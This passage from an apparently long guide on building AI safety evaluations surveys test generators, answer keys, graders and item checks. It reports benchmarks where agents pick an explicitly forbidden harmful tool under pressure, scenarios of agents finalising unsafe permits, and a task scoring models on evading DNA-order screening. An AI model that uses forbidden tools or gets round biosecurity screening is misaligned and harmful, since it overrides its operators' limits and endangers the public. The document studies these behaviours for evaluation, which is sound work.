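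DeepSeek-V3's result is the most useful one for people who want to automate evaluations. Its tests matched the attack tree better with STAF, but none of the scored scripts could run because the model left plain-language placeholders in the code. Up to four rounds of review didn't fix this, even though the reviewing prompt specifically covered whether the scripts would run. The reviewer only read the scripts, and Khule and colleagues suggest giving it error messages from actual runs. Those messages would have exposed the placeholders immediately.

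Both models date from early 2025, and a current one would probably leave far fewer placeholders, which might not be entirely good. Khule and colleagues explain that the attack tree lacks basic details such as message addresses and connection speeds, so people have to adjust the tests by hand. GPT-4.1's published scripts still contain specific addresses. These are common in car diagnostics and may well be right, but a wrong address can make a test fail silently. A placeholder is safer in that respect because the engineer can see that something is missing.

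All the versions also wrote tests that involved physically tampering with the car. The researchers excluded these because a Python script can't carry them out. A threat model for a biological attack would contain many more physical steps that a script can't perform.

### Scenarios written for AI models

Using language models to write evaluations of other language models goes back to two 2022 papers by Ethan Perez and colleagues. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, one model wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful replies from another. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* used models to write 154 test sets on subjects such as whether a model expresses a desire for more power or repeats its user's opinions. Most items were short questions with a fixed choice of answers. Crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the answer labels, although later checks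 found defects in some of the items.

Those tests mostly measured inclination (what a model tends to do) rather than capability (what it can do). Most of the newer generators also produce tests of inclination. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) treats the AI agent itself as the threat actor. In each scenario, the agent has a task and two tools described as achieving the same result, one safe and the other harmful and explicitly forbidden. The benchmark measures how often the agent uses the forbidden tool under pressure.

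People write a seed for each scenario, consisting of a field (such as cybersecurity), a workplace, a job and a dangerous capability. A language model then builds the scenario in five stages. First, it describes the starting situation and what success would look like if the agent took the safe route or the harmful one. Second, it creates the tools and the facts that the agent knows or has to find out. Third, it writes the agent's duties, including a warning about the harmful tool. Fourth, it writes the opening message. Fifth, it writes 12 increasingly insistent messages for each of six kinds of pressure, such as a deadline or a lack of resources. Each stage has to pass checks by a program and a language model before the next begins.

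One of the program's checks tests whether the agent can obtain the information the safe tool requires. Every tool's inputs and outputs must come from a fixed list of facts, so the program can work out which facts the agent can gain from those it already has. Suppose the agent knows a server's name and the safe tool requires an approval code. One tool takes the name and returns a ticket number, and another takes the ticket number and returns the code. The program traces these steps and confirms that the agent can get the code. If the writer model had forgotten the second tool, the program would reject the scenario without anyone having to judge how well it was written.

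The "solvable" check shows only that the agent can get everything it needs to call the safe tool. Sehwag and colleagues deliberately make that tool return an error every time, so only the harmful tool can finish the job. A program also can't tell whether a scenario is realistic, and experts from Scale AI reviewed the whole benchmark for quality.

The final set has 979 scenarios. Each appears once with each of six kinds of pressure, which gives the headline figure of 5,874 tasks. Small details in what the writer model produces can change the results a lot. OpenAI's o4-mini chose the harmful tool 15.8% of the time when its name sounded harmful and 59.3% of the time when its name sounded harmless, though the tool's function and the warning about it were the same. A generator that writes thousands of tools must also name them, so its designers should set a naming rule in advance.

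*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses more human-written examples. It divides unsafe behaviour by AI agents into 16 categories, each with a written specification of the failure, the limits of the agent's authority, the safe and risky courses of action, and how to judge the result. Experts wrote seven complete scenarios per category. GPT-5.4 expanded each set into 100 candidates, and a filter kept 60 while limiting how many had similar subjects or tools. Including the expert-written ones, there are 1,072 scenarios. People wrote 112 of these and guided the rest, although the paper's title describes the framework as "fully automated".

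In one scenario, an agent handles building permits. A summary states that a building has passed all its inspections, but the original records show that the fire inspection has to be repeated. A simulated user then presses the agent to finalise the permit. Two students with a background in AI each reviewed 160 of the generated scenarios, and 95.9% of their ratings were acceptable or better on all three measures. That figure may overstate the scenarios' quality, because the sample followed the order left by the filter and wasn't random.

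*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) requires even less human input. A researcher describes one behaviour, and the tool generates many scenarios to measure how often and how severely that behaviour occurs. Anthropic, which released Bloom, contrasts it with its earlier tool Petri, which scores many behaviours at once in scenarios the user supplies.

### Why tests of capability are harder to generate

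PropensityBench and ForesightSafety-SAGE can both use fake tools. For example, when an agent calls a tool that finalises a permit, the software only has to record the call and return a plausible message. Any competent agent can make that call, so the scenario shows what the agent chose but doesn't measure its skill.

The difficult part of a capability test item has to be real. To test whether a model can exploit a software flaw, for example, the item needs working software that contains the flaw, and the exploit has to work for the same reason it would work elsewhere. If a language model merely simulated the server's responses, it might accept an attack that would fail on a real server or reject one that would succeed. This requirement is probably the main reason there are more generators for tests of inclination than for tests of dangerous capability.

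*CVE-Factory* (2026) generates capability tests by turning public records of known software flaws into complete tasks, each with a working environment, test scripts and a description. The first three of its six stages generate these parts separately, and the last three check them against each other and make them consistent, which addresses the main weakness of STAF's review loop.

However, the generator's input is a list of flaws, not a threat model, so it doesn't specify an actor, budget or baseline. The paper describes the main task of code security as finding and fixing flaws, which only partly overlaps with an attacker's skills. To use such a generator for the data theft example, an evaluator would have to select flaws that fit step B or C and that the group could plausibly use. The flaws are also public, so the target model's training data may include them. Jin and colleagues point out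 that such contamination complicates any fixed set of questions.

*SpecOps* (2026) generates tasks and their environments for testing AI agents on real operating systems. It looks for ordinary failures rather than dangerous skills, but it would be useful for the same engineering problem in dangerous-capability evaluations. The paper reports that OSWorld, an earlier benchmark of computer tasks, took more than 1,800 hours of manual work for 369 tasks, or about five hours each. In FUSE, Jin and colleagues avoid much of that work by taking questions from benchmarks that experts have already written and automating only the escalation of the prompts.

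| Generator | What people supply | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| PropensityBench | A field, workplace, job and capability for each scenario | Inclination |
| ForesightSafety-SAGE | Specifications of 16 kinds of failure, with 112 scenarios | Inclination |
| Bloom | A description of one behaviour | Inclination |
| CVE-Factory | Records of known flaws | Capability in software security |
| SpecOps | An AI agent to test | Ordinary capability |
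| FUSE | Questions from expert-written benchmarks | Dangerous capability |

An inclination score can't substitute for a capability score. A model that always refuses to use the forbidden tool may still be able to break into a network for somebody who gets past its refusals. Conversely, Sehwag and colleagues found that models often chose dangerous tools for actions they couldn't have carried out unaided.

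### Comparing rules with language models

| | Rule-based generation | Generation by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Every test follows from the threat model | The model may drift from it or add to it |
| Breadth | Only listed steps and routes | Varied settings and details, with many repeats |
| Cost | High at the start, then almost nothing per test | Low at the start, then review of every test |
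| Repeatability | Same input, same tests | Tests change from run to run unless somebody saves them |
| Missing detail | The tool stops or leaves a gap | The model may fill the gap with a guess |

When generating tests for dangerous capabilities, it matters most to stay faithful to the threat model and to handle missing details properly, and rule-based tools are better than language models at both. A low score can be falsely reassuring if the test has drifted from the threat model. Where the threat model has a gap, a rule-based tool should label the case "undefined" and continue with the label visible, as in the library example.

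Using a language model instead of a rule-based tool saves less effort than it seems to. Building a Petri net is slow, but an evaluator can reuse it for each new model. A language model can quickly draft 60 tests from an attack tree, but someone then has to review them to find the 22 that are distinct. Having another model do the review takes less human effort, but DeepSeek-V3's scripts show how it can fail. Khule and colleagues also found that repeated rounds of review used a lot of resources on complex systems.

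Repeatability helps evaluators compare two models on the same items, but they also want new items when the old ones have leaked into training data. A rule-based tool can produce new items only if somebody adds to its input. Jia and colleagues set GPT-5.4 to vary its output when it wrote scenarios, and turned the variation off when it judged them.

Language models are clearly better than rule-based tools at generating a broad range of material. No list of commands would have produced a believable building department with a half-finished fire inspection. A simulated company needs thousands of files and emails, and an engineer using rule-based tools would have to write them all or use obvious dummy text, which might allow the target model to detect that it is in a test.

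### Letting rules fix the structure

Most of the better generators combine rule-based tools with language models. In PropensityBench, people choose the seed and a program enforces the connections between tools, while a language model writes the rest. STAF's attack tree and protocol model also provide structure, but only as text in a prompt, so nothing ensures that the language model's output follows them.

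Santra, Kirat and colleagues (2026), in *ACaM*, state the principle for a different problem, working out what an AI agent's tools allow it to do. A program analyses the tools' code, and a language model interprets whatever the code's structure can't settle, but the language model cannot override a fact that the program has established. For example, fixed rules label each data channel as public, internal or secret, and the language model can raise the label but not lower it. The system marks code it can't analyse as "unknown" rather than "safe".

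In tests, the combined system scored 0.980 out of 1 at reconstructing planted threats that spanned several tools. The best system that used only a language model scored 0.903, and systems that used only program analysis scored 0.342 or less. This suggests that the language model accounted for much of the combined system's accuracy and that the rules removed many of the remaining errors. However, the comparison is somewhat unfair to rule-based systems, because older analysis tools cannot represent an AI agent's choice of tools.

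The same division would work for the data theft example. Suppose an evaluator wants a test of the route A-B-D.

| Part of the test | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The route | A program reads it from the attack tree |
| The group's skill, time and money | A program copies them from the threat model |
| Starting and finishing conditions | A program copies them from each step |
| The kind of flaw behind B | A program takes the next value on the coverage list |
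| The company, its staff, files and emails | The writer model invents them |
| The settings that create the flaw | The writer model drafts them, and a script tries the attack |
| Anything the threat model leaves blank | Generation stops until its authors answer |

The last row is the most important, and the one people will be most tempted to skip. It makes the generator slower and more annoying to use than a writer model that always produces something, but it leaves the decision to the people who know the threat.

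This only works for details that have a field. Evaluators won't think to include a field for every detail that affects a test, such as whether the company's files have helpful names, and the writer model will still choose the ones they leave out. Evaluators can find some of these by generating the same item several times and comparing the versions, much as they would look for ambiguity in the threat model. If the target model's score changes a lot between versions, the detail that differs should probably have a field.

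A fixed structure also prevents the writer model from testing a route that the experts missed. A simple solution is to have the model list new routes separately. If the experts accept one, they add it to the attack tree, and the program generates tests for it like any other. STAF instead sends the reviewing model's list of missing threats straight back to the writer model, which can then write tests for a threat before a person has decided that it belongs in the tree.

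## Deciding what counts as success: answer keys and graders

A program can read the route A-B-D from an attack tree, and a writer model can invent a company around it, but the evaluation still needs a way to decide whether the target model stole the records. Software engineers call this the oracle problem. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr et al., 2015) describes it as the challenge of telling a system's correct behaviour from its incorrect behaviour for a given input. By then, researchers had spent nearly four decades automating the choice of inputs, and had made much more progress on that than on the oracle problem.

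Barr and colleagues compare real oracles with an imaginary one, the "ground truth", that always gives the right answer. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. In a capability test, accepting an outcome means recording a success. An unsound oracle therefore makes a model look more dangerous than it is, while an incomplete one misses real successes and gives false reassurance. An oracle can't generally be both sound and complete. Evaluators who have to choose should usually prefer completeness, because they can investigate doubtful successes afterwards.

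### Where an oracle can come from

The best source for an answer key is a specification, such as a bank's rules for its card. A threat model predicts much less about what should happen, but a program can still check whether a step's finishing condition is met, such as "the records are on the attackers' own computer".

Engineers also use the current behaviour of the card's program as an answer key. Before changing part of the program, they record what the old version does, and afterwards they check that the rest still works the same way. This is called regression testing, and it can't catch errors that the old version already had. A capability test could similarly use an existing model's answers as the key, but a newer model would then be marked wrong wherever it had improved.

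When nobody knows the right output, a grader can check whether two outputs are related as they should be. Two cards that receive the same PINs should react in the same way, and a target model that scales a laboratory recipe to twice the volume should double the ingredients. If the model doesn't double them, at least one of its answers is wrong, but both could still be wrong even if it does.

When success can't be checked automatically, a person has to judge it. People can apply unwritten expectations but are slow and expensive. Some software failures, such as crashes, are obvious without any specification, but a dangerous skill rarely has such a clear sign.

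### What happens when language models write the oracles

Most tools that use language models to write oracles show the model the program being tested. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reports that 75% do this, while 30% supply a specification. The danger is that the model will describe what the program does instead of what it should do.

*Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis, 2024) tested this on code from 24 Java projects. The researchers showed four models a test with its expected result and asked whether that result was correct. In the two most relevant conditions it always was, but in one of them the researchers had planted a fault in the code. Given the fullest context, GPT-4o-mini accepted the correct result 60% of the time when the code was sound and 47% of the time when it was faulty. The other three models also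 tended to accept it less often when the code was faulty.

The models also relied heavily on names to infer what the code was for. In a separate experiment, replacing meaningful test and variable names with labels such as "test0" and "var1" reduced GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 62.5% to 47.1%.

In a follow-up, *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) studied how well models test for their own mistakes. They had five models write programs for tasks from three benchmarks, kept the faulty program whose fault was hardest to detect for each task, and then asked for tests. Tests written from the task description alone detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% for tests a model wrote in the same conversation, after the faulty program.

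Supplying the description as well as the code raised detection by an average of only 1.9 percentage points over the code alone, so the models seem to have largely ignored the description once they could see a program. Asking them to reason step by step or to verify their own tests didn't solve the problem either. Measuring coverage wouldn't have revealed the problem, since most sets of tests ran more than 95% of the lines whether or not they caught the fault.

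Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, report more encouraging results. For 36 real Java bugs, they gave two models the faulty code and a test with its expected result (the oracle) removed, and asked them to supply the missing oracle. About 54% of the oracles failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected version when the models saw the whole surrounding class, compared with about 40% when they saw less code.

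Seeing more of the faulty code helped in this study. The two results are compatible, because these models had no written description for the code to distract them from. Their task was also easier, since every test already contained an input that triggered the bug. A model can sometimes infer the intended behaviour from faulty code, but a description is a better source if one exists.

Wrong oracles can also last a long time. For *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) planted 60,780 small faults in 145 past changes to SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python projects. They kept the faults that the project's own tests missed but some test could detect. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote tests for the changed code without seeing the correct version, and the researchers ran each test on both the faulty and correct versions.

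Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests enforced the fault, meaning they passed on the faulty code and failed on the correct code. Only 2.4–4.8% revealed it. Most of the others gave the same result on both versions. In one SciPy case, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call produced an error. The generated test required that error, so it would have failed once the code was repaired.

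Charoosaei and colleagues tracked 2,480 pairs, each made up of a fault and a test that catches it, through up to 49 later changes. By the end, 83–91% of the tests still caught their faults, and nearly all the rest had dropped out because developers had rewritten the code. The projects' own tests caught the fault at some point for 36% of the pairs in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

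The rule for accepting tests is part of the problem. Existing tools usually keep a test only if it passes on the code they were given, so they would have discarded every test that revealed a fault. The researchers kept the failing tests to count them. An evaluation pipeline would have a similar flaw if it kept only the items on which a current model's answer matches the answer key. It would discard hard items with correct keys and keep items on which the model and the key give the same wrong answer.

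The faults in this study were artificial, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model, so the percentages may not apply to real bugs or stronger models. But the wider literature suggests the problem is general. Chu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation*, reviewed 178 publications and found that feeding error messages back to a model helps it write tests that run, but making sure the tests' expected results are correct remains an open problem.

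### When no answer counts as a pass

A test can run without errors and still have a faulty oracle, as one script in the STAF paper shows. GPT-4.1 wrote the script alone, as a baseline. The script sends a control unit in a car a message that is too short, then waits up to five seconds for a reply. It prints "[PASS]" if the unit replies with an error code and a warning if the unit replies with anything else. If no reply arrives, it also prints "[PASS]", with a note that the unit may be "securely ignoring invalid input".

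No branch of the script can report a failure, so an unplugged unit would also pass. A unit that crashed because of the message would pass too, even though the script's comments list a crash as something to watch for.

The version that GPT-4.1 wrote with STAF and a protocol model is better. After the attack, it sends the unit an ordinary message and treats no reply as a possible crash. But the published part never checks that the unit was responding before the attack, so a loose cable would look like a successful attack. A sound test would send the ordinary message before and after the attack, and record "inconclusive" if the first one got no reply.

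In a capability test, the equivalent mistake is to record everything except a success as "not capable".

| What happened | What a careless script records | What it should record |
|---|---|---|
| The target model submitted a wrong answer | Not capable | Failed attempt |
| A tool crashed | Not capable | Invalid run, to repair and repeat |
| The target model refused | Not capable | Refusal, counted separately |
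| The budget ran out during useful work | Not capable | Unfinished, with the budget stated |

Liu and colleagues ran into the second problem while developing ABC-Bench. Their AI agents regularly looked online for a laboratory kit's manual, but the web tool couldn't retrieve it, although the human experts could read it easily. The researchers noticed and put a copy in the test environment. If they had looked only at the scores, they might have blamed the models.

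The scores exclude refusals, and refusal rates are reported separately. On one task, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of the samples and got a perfect score on the rest. Counting refusals as zeros would have cut its score from 1.00 to 0.42. On another task, three of the newest models refused every sample, so they have no score. Readers could have mistaken a zero for evidence that the models lacked the skill.

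### Five ways to score a dangerous capability

| Method | What speaks for it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden token | Needs no judgement | A shortcut may lead to the token, and near misses score nothing |
| Program check of an artefact | Accepts solutions nobody expected | Covers only what a program can check |
| Answer key | Cheap and repeatable | The key may be wrong, and the model may guess or remember the answer |
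| Rubric with a model grader | Can mark long written answers | The grader may reward text that merely sounds right |
| Expert | Can notice problems the rubric omits | Slow and expensive, and experts may disagree |

A hidden token is a piece of text that the target model can obtain only by completing the task, such as the administrator's password hash in Zero Energy. The program grades the task by comparing two strings, which requires no interpretation. Hidden tokens work well for tasks that involve breaking into computers because the goal of an attack is often to reach something. Their main weakness is that a model can reach the token without completing every stage on the way, as happened with the misconfigured router on Zero Energy. Testers can reduce cheating by generating a new token for each run, so that a published solution doesn't contain it.

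Other tasks produce an artefact, such as code or a design, that a program can examine. ABC-Bench, an example from biology, has three tasks, and SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* explains what a full score on each requires. The scores below are averages out of 1 and exclude refusals.

| Task | What the program checks | Best model | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
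| Design DNA fragments | They fit together into the target sequence, and a supplier could make them | 1.00 (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.33 |
| Evade screening of DNA orders | They get past three screening methods and still fit together | 0.78 (Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 0.22 |
| Program a laboratory robot | The script uses the right amounts, equipment and steps | 1.00 (Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) | 0.20 |

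No expert has to read the submissions, and the check doesn't depend on how a model found its solution. This is especially useful for the screening task, which has no published method on which to base an answer key.

Liu and colleagues also tried one of the tasks in a real laboratory. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote scripts for a robot, and sequencing confirmed that all three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The model did better than in the simulated test, probably because a person ran each script and passed error messages back until it worked. In the simulated test, the model could run its own scripts but didn't always check them thoroughly. The laboratory result is good evidence that such scripts can work, but it doesn't directly check the simulated scores, because the model had more help and used a different robot.

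Each task awards partial credit, so submissions that each met about half the criteria could average 0.57 even if none of them would have worked. For most threat models, the share of complete successes is more relevant. Checking answers with a program also favours tasks that a model can complete by writing code. SecureBio notes that the experts most consistently fell behind on coding, and thinks the screening task, where they were most competitive, may be the better measure of danger. Choosing a grading method for convenience can change which capability the test measures.

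An answer key can test knowledge that produces no artefact. Errors in the key matter most when a model's score is near a threshold. Suppose novices score 60%, and evaluators treat any lower score as strong evidence that a model lacks the capability. A model that knows 65% of the answers should pass this threshold. But if 10% of the key's answers are wrong and the model gets no credit on those questions, it will score about 58.5% (0.9 × 65%), and the evaluators will be falsely reassured.

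Long written answers, such as laboratory protocols, have no single correct wording, so evaluators grade them with a rubric, a list of points that a good answer should contain. Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a research institute, made an early attempt to automate this grading in *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*. Eleven models wrote step-by-step instructions for common laboratory techniques, and an automated grader marked them. In preliminary checks, the grader matched human experts who used the same rubrics. The researchers wanted a more rigorous study before drawing firm conclusions, and said the order and clarity of the steps were hard to capture in a rubric.

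Later experience justifies the caution. The model grader in FUSE gave much higher scores than the human experts did. Some graders also give higher scores to answers from the same model, a problem that a later section covers. Even perfect agreement with experts would show only that the grader judges a protocol as they do, because neither would have tested it in a laboratory.

Liu and colleagues rank fully automated scoring first, validated model graders second and human scoring last, mainly because evaluators need to test many models quickly and reproducibly. That order makes sense for running a test repeatedly, but experts and real experiments should come first when checking whether the scoring is correct. A sensible compromise is for experts to mark a sample of answers, including some that the grader marked wrong, since a mistake there could hide a capability.

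### Why the writer model should not have to know the answer

Barr and colleagues quote an old description of software that is especially hard to test: programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place". Dangerous-capability evaluations pose a similar problem, because they are most useful for models that may be able to do something no earlier model could, and the writer model will often be one of those earlier models.

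Suppose a writer model can solve 60% of the items it writes, and its answers serve as the answer key. A stronger target model can solve 90% of the same items. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated and their wrong answers never match, the target model will score 54% (0.6 × 0.9). An exact copy of the writer model could score close to 100% by repeating the same mistakes, so the test could rank the weaker model far above the stronger one.

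The errors would also be concentrated in the hardest items, which are the ones that could reveal a new capability. Starting a fresh conversation isn't enough to remove them. In the 2026 study by Konstantinou and colleagues, models that saw only the task description still missed three quarters of the faults, partly because the researchers had selected faults that were hard to find.

When software engineers don't know what a program's correct output should be, they sometimes have a separate team write a second version and compare the outputs. Evaluators could compare answers from several models in the same way. As with ambiguity, disagreement would be a useful warning that some answers may be wrong, but agreement would be much weaker evidence that they are right.

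A better approach is to build the task backwards from a known solution. Anyone can multiply two large prime numbers and challenge someone else to factor the product, even if they couldn't factor it themselves. In the data theft example, a writer model could put a known flaw into the company's network, confirm with a script that the flaw gives wider access, and give the target model the network without the script. For a question about laboratory work, it could take a protocol that a laboratory has used successfully, change one step, and write a question about why the experiment fails. The changed step is the answer, so the writer model doesn't need the skill to find the error.

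The writer model needs to confirm that its change matters. Charoosaei and colleagues planted faults in software projects and gave an AI model up to eight attempts to write a test that detected each fault the projects' own tests had missed. It succeeded for only 41% of these faults in SciPy and Qiskit and 72% in pandas. Some of the undetected faults may have been real but difficult to detect, while others made no difference to what the program did. With software, the model can at least run both versions. An altered protocol may still work, and without an experiment or an expert to check, the writer model could easily produce an answer key that wrongly treats a harmless change as an error.

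The target model may also find a different solution that is just as good, such as exploiting a second flaw in the network that nobody planted or a real weakness in the original protocol. A key that accepts only the planted answer would mark that solution wrong, possibly penalizing a model that is more capable than the writer. The known solution should therefore prove that the task can be solved, while the oracle checks the result. AISI's password hash checked results this way on Zero Energy and accepted routes that AISI had never planned.

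## Checking the generated tests before they are used

Someone should run each generated item's reference solution to prove that the item can be solved. This is one of five checks that an item should pass before its result counts towards a score.

| Check | Flaws it catches |
|---|---|
| Does the item run from start to finish? | Missing files, crashes, placeholders in the code |
| Can a reference solution or an expert pass it? | Unsolvable tasks, hidden requirements, wrong answer keys |
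| Can anyone pass it without the capability? | Shortcuts, guessable answers, graders that accept too much |
| Do stronger models do better on it than weaker ones? | Items that measure something else, or no longer tell models apart |
| Is it a near-copy of another item? | Inflated counts |

The order matters because an item that doesn't run will also fail the second check, without showing whether its answer key is right. Many benchmark builders skip some or all of these checks. *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) reports that 46.0% of the code benchmarks it surveyed took no measures to ensure data quality and only 32.9% removed duplicates.

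### Running the item and solving it

Software researchers have a simple routine for the first check. For *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) used three tools to generate tests for Java programs. They deleted every test that didn't compile, failed on the correct version of the program, or gave different results from run to run. They stopped when a set passed five times in a row. Five runs catch only fairly severe instability, since a set that fails at random 20% of the time still has about a one in three chance of passing all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

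An item that ran last month may not run today. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) audited Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks for AI agents, and found defects in 28 of them. In 43% of the defective tasks, something outside the task, such as a software package or a website, had changed since the benchmark came out. The cheaper models they used as auditors often disagreed about which tasks had this problem, so they relied on rerunning the reference solutions instead.

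Rerunning the reference solution also tests whether a task's resource limits are high enough. On some tasks, the solution or the grader had hit the memory or disk limit. Buchanan and colleagues raised the tight limits until the reference solution had at least 1.5 times what it needed. That margin is modest, because a model that has to find the answer needs far more time than a script that already contains it. When they extended the time limit, a 20-percentage-point gap between two harnesses running GPT-5.4 disappeared.

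A reference solution can pass an item even when the grader requires something the instructions omit, which makes the item unfair to anyone else who attempts it. In one Terminal-Bench task, the grader required a database file to stay identical byte for byte, but the instructions didn't mention this. Whoever wrote the solution knew the rule or happened to follow it. Mismatches between instructions and grader were the most common defect, affecting 57% of the 28 tasks. To catch them, someone who has seen only the instructions should also attempt the item. For an item testing step B of the data theft, a script should carry out the planned attack, and then a security tester who hasn't seen the script should try the item.

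The second attempt also shows whether the grader accepts a correct answer in a different form. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which one language model judges all the answers. On 47 of 500 tasks, the judge rejected a correct answer after the auditors reworded it. On 72, it changed its verdict when given the same input again.

Evaluators can check items already in use for the same flaws by reviewing recorded failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) describes a good design for this, in which two language models and two groups of people independently sort 150 failed runs into real failures, correct work that the grader rejected, broken tasks, and cases with too little evidence to decide. The people don't see the models' labels or each other's. This design can't find undeserved passes, but it is aimed at the errors that make a model seem less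 capable than it is.

### Passing without the capability

A well-known way to check multiple-choice questions for shortcuts is to hide the question and show a model only the answers. If the model still picks the right one, something in the answers may reveal which is correct.

*BenchMarker* (2026) explains why some of these successes are harmless. In its example, a model sees four options without the question: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. The model might take a shortcut and pick the soda can because it is the only drink. It might also work out that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and answer that question. *BenchMarker* therefore has three models reason step by step and guess the missing question, then takes a majority vote.

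A majority vote among three models is useful because a single model guessing at random gets a quarter of four-choice questions right. Two or more of three independent guessers will still be right about 16% of the time, so an evaluator who deletes every question that models get right from the answer choices alone will delete some sound ones.

Shortcuts were common in the biosecurity part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, the best-known set of questions on dangerous biology. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed the questions with exploitable answers, about 32% of the total, leaving 868 of 1,273. Deleting that many could leave a step of the threat model with no questions. Evaluators can sometimes save a question by removing the answer options and rewriting it so that it makes sense without them, as *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) did with the same benchmark, but somebody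 then has to grade the written answers.

Larger models also seem better at exploiting the answer options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) reports signs of this even with the correct answer removed. Evaluators should therefore run the shortcut test with the strongest model available and repeat it when a stronger one appears.

Agent tasks need a different test because there are no options to show. The simplest is to submit nothing and confirm that the grader records a failure. A stricter one is to submit a correct solution with a necessary piece missing. *Veritas* did this with DeepSWE, a benchmark of programming tasks, and the incomplete solution got full marks on 36 of the 106 tasks audited.

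### Planting faults on purpose

Removing a piece of a correct solution is a small-scale version of mutation testing. In the usual form, a tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a different constant, a different comparison or a deleted statement. The tool runs the tests on each mutant and counts it as detected if at least one test fails. The mutation score is the share of mutants detected.

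The two faulty bank cards described earlier are mutants. The test with three wrong PINs detects the card that blocks too late but not the one that never resets its count, so the test scores 50%. A third mutant might replace "block when the count equals three" with "block when the count is three or more". The count never goes above three, so this card behaves exactly like the original and no test can detect it. Such "equivalent" mutants lower the score without revealing any weakness in the tests.

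Mutants are artificial, so they are useful only if tests that catch them also catch real faults. Just and colleagues tested this with 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults that developers had found and fixed in five Java programs. They compared the developers' tests with and without a test that exposed a given fault. Some faults had several such tests, so this gave 480 pairs. If mutants are good substitutes for real faults, the set that includes the exposing test should also catch more mutants.

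In 75% of the pairs, the set of tests that was better at finding real faults also detected more mutants, partly because its extra test ran more code. Among the 258 pairs where the extra test didn't run more code, the better set still detected more mutants 59% of the time, though usually only one to three more. A mutation score can therefore barely change when a set of tests gets better at finding real faults.

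Just and colleagues then generated 35,141 sets of tests automatically. Sets that exposed a real fault tended to have higher mutation scores than sets that did not, even when the comparison included only mutants in code that both sets ran. In four of the five programs, the mutation score was a significantly better predictor of real fault detection than the share of statements the tests ran.

For 27% of the real faults, the tests that exposed them detected no additional mutants. Better mutation tools could fix about a third of these cases. The rest, 17% of all the faults, had no obvious equivalent among small changes, mostly because the programmer had chosen the wrong algorithm. Researchers still disagree about how closely mutants match real faults. It seems fair to treat a low mutation score as a sign of poor tests, and a high one as evidence only about the kinds of fault that somebody planted.

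### Models and people with known abilities

The result of a capability item should depend on whether the test-taker has the skill. To check this, evaluators need a model or person known to have the skill and one known to lack it, just as mutation testing uses a correct program and a copy with a deliberate bug.

| Has the skill | Lacks the skill | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Passes | Fails | The item works |
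| Fails | Fails | It is unsolvable, or the grader rejects correct work |
| Passes | Passes | It has a shortcut, or it is too easy |
| Fails | Passes | The answer key is wrong |

The two models used to check an item should differ as little as possible except in their knowledge of weapons. A small model will fail most items that a large one passes, but it may fail because it can't follow the instructions or handle a long document. The item would then appear to test knowledge of weapons even if it required none. Mutants in software testing have a similar problem, because they imitate small slips well but not wrong algorithms.

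*Deep Ignorance* provides a much better control. It trained models on text with dangerous knowledge filtered out, so they should be able to read a question without knowing the answer. These models did substantially better on the questions with shortcuts than on the rest, which suggests that the shortcuts were real. Training such models from scratch is expensive, but evaluators can reuse them for every new set of questions in the same field.

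People can also serve as controls. The biologists who took ABC-Bench without AI should have had the skill, although their low scores show that a qualification doesn't guarantee it. Novices can serve as controls who should lack the skill. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet. An item that the internet-only group passes can't show much uplift.

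Often no existing model has the skill being tested, so evaluators should keep an item that every model fails if a script or an expert can pass it, and discard or repair it otherwise. *SSP-Bench* (2026), a framework for generating safety benchmarks, looks for items that are both difficult and able to separate models, and notes that an item every model fails doesn't separate them. Discarding such items makes sense for ranking models, but a dangerous-capability evaluation may need exactly these items. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and if AISI had kept only tests that an existing model could pass, it might have discarded this range before the Astra models arrived.

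*SSP-Bench* also recommends generating the whole set of tests again and checking whether the new set ranks the models in the same order. This is a useful check on the generator, but a set can rank models consistently and still measure the wrong thing.

### Item response theory

With results from enough models, evaluators can calculate how well each item separates them. Item response theory is a statistical method, common in educational testing, that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item from the same table of results. In one standard version, the chance that a model passes an item is

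P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty passes half the time. For multiple-choice questions, a third property can be added to allow for guessing.

The information an item gives about a model is a²P(1 − P), which is highest when the result is hardest to predict. The table shows an invented item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 2.

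| Model's ability | Chance of passing | Information |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 0.42 |
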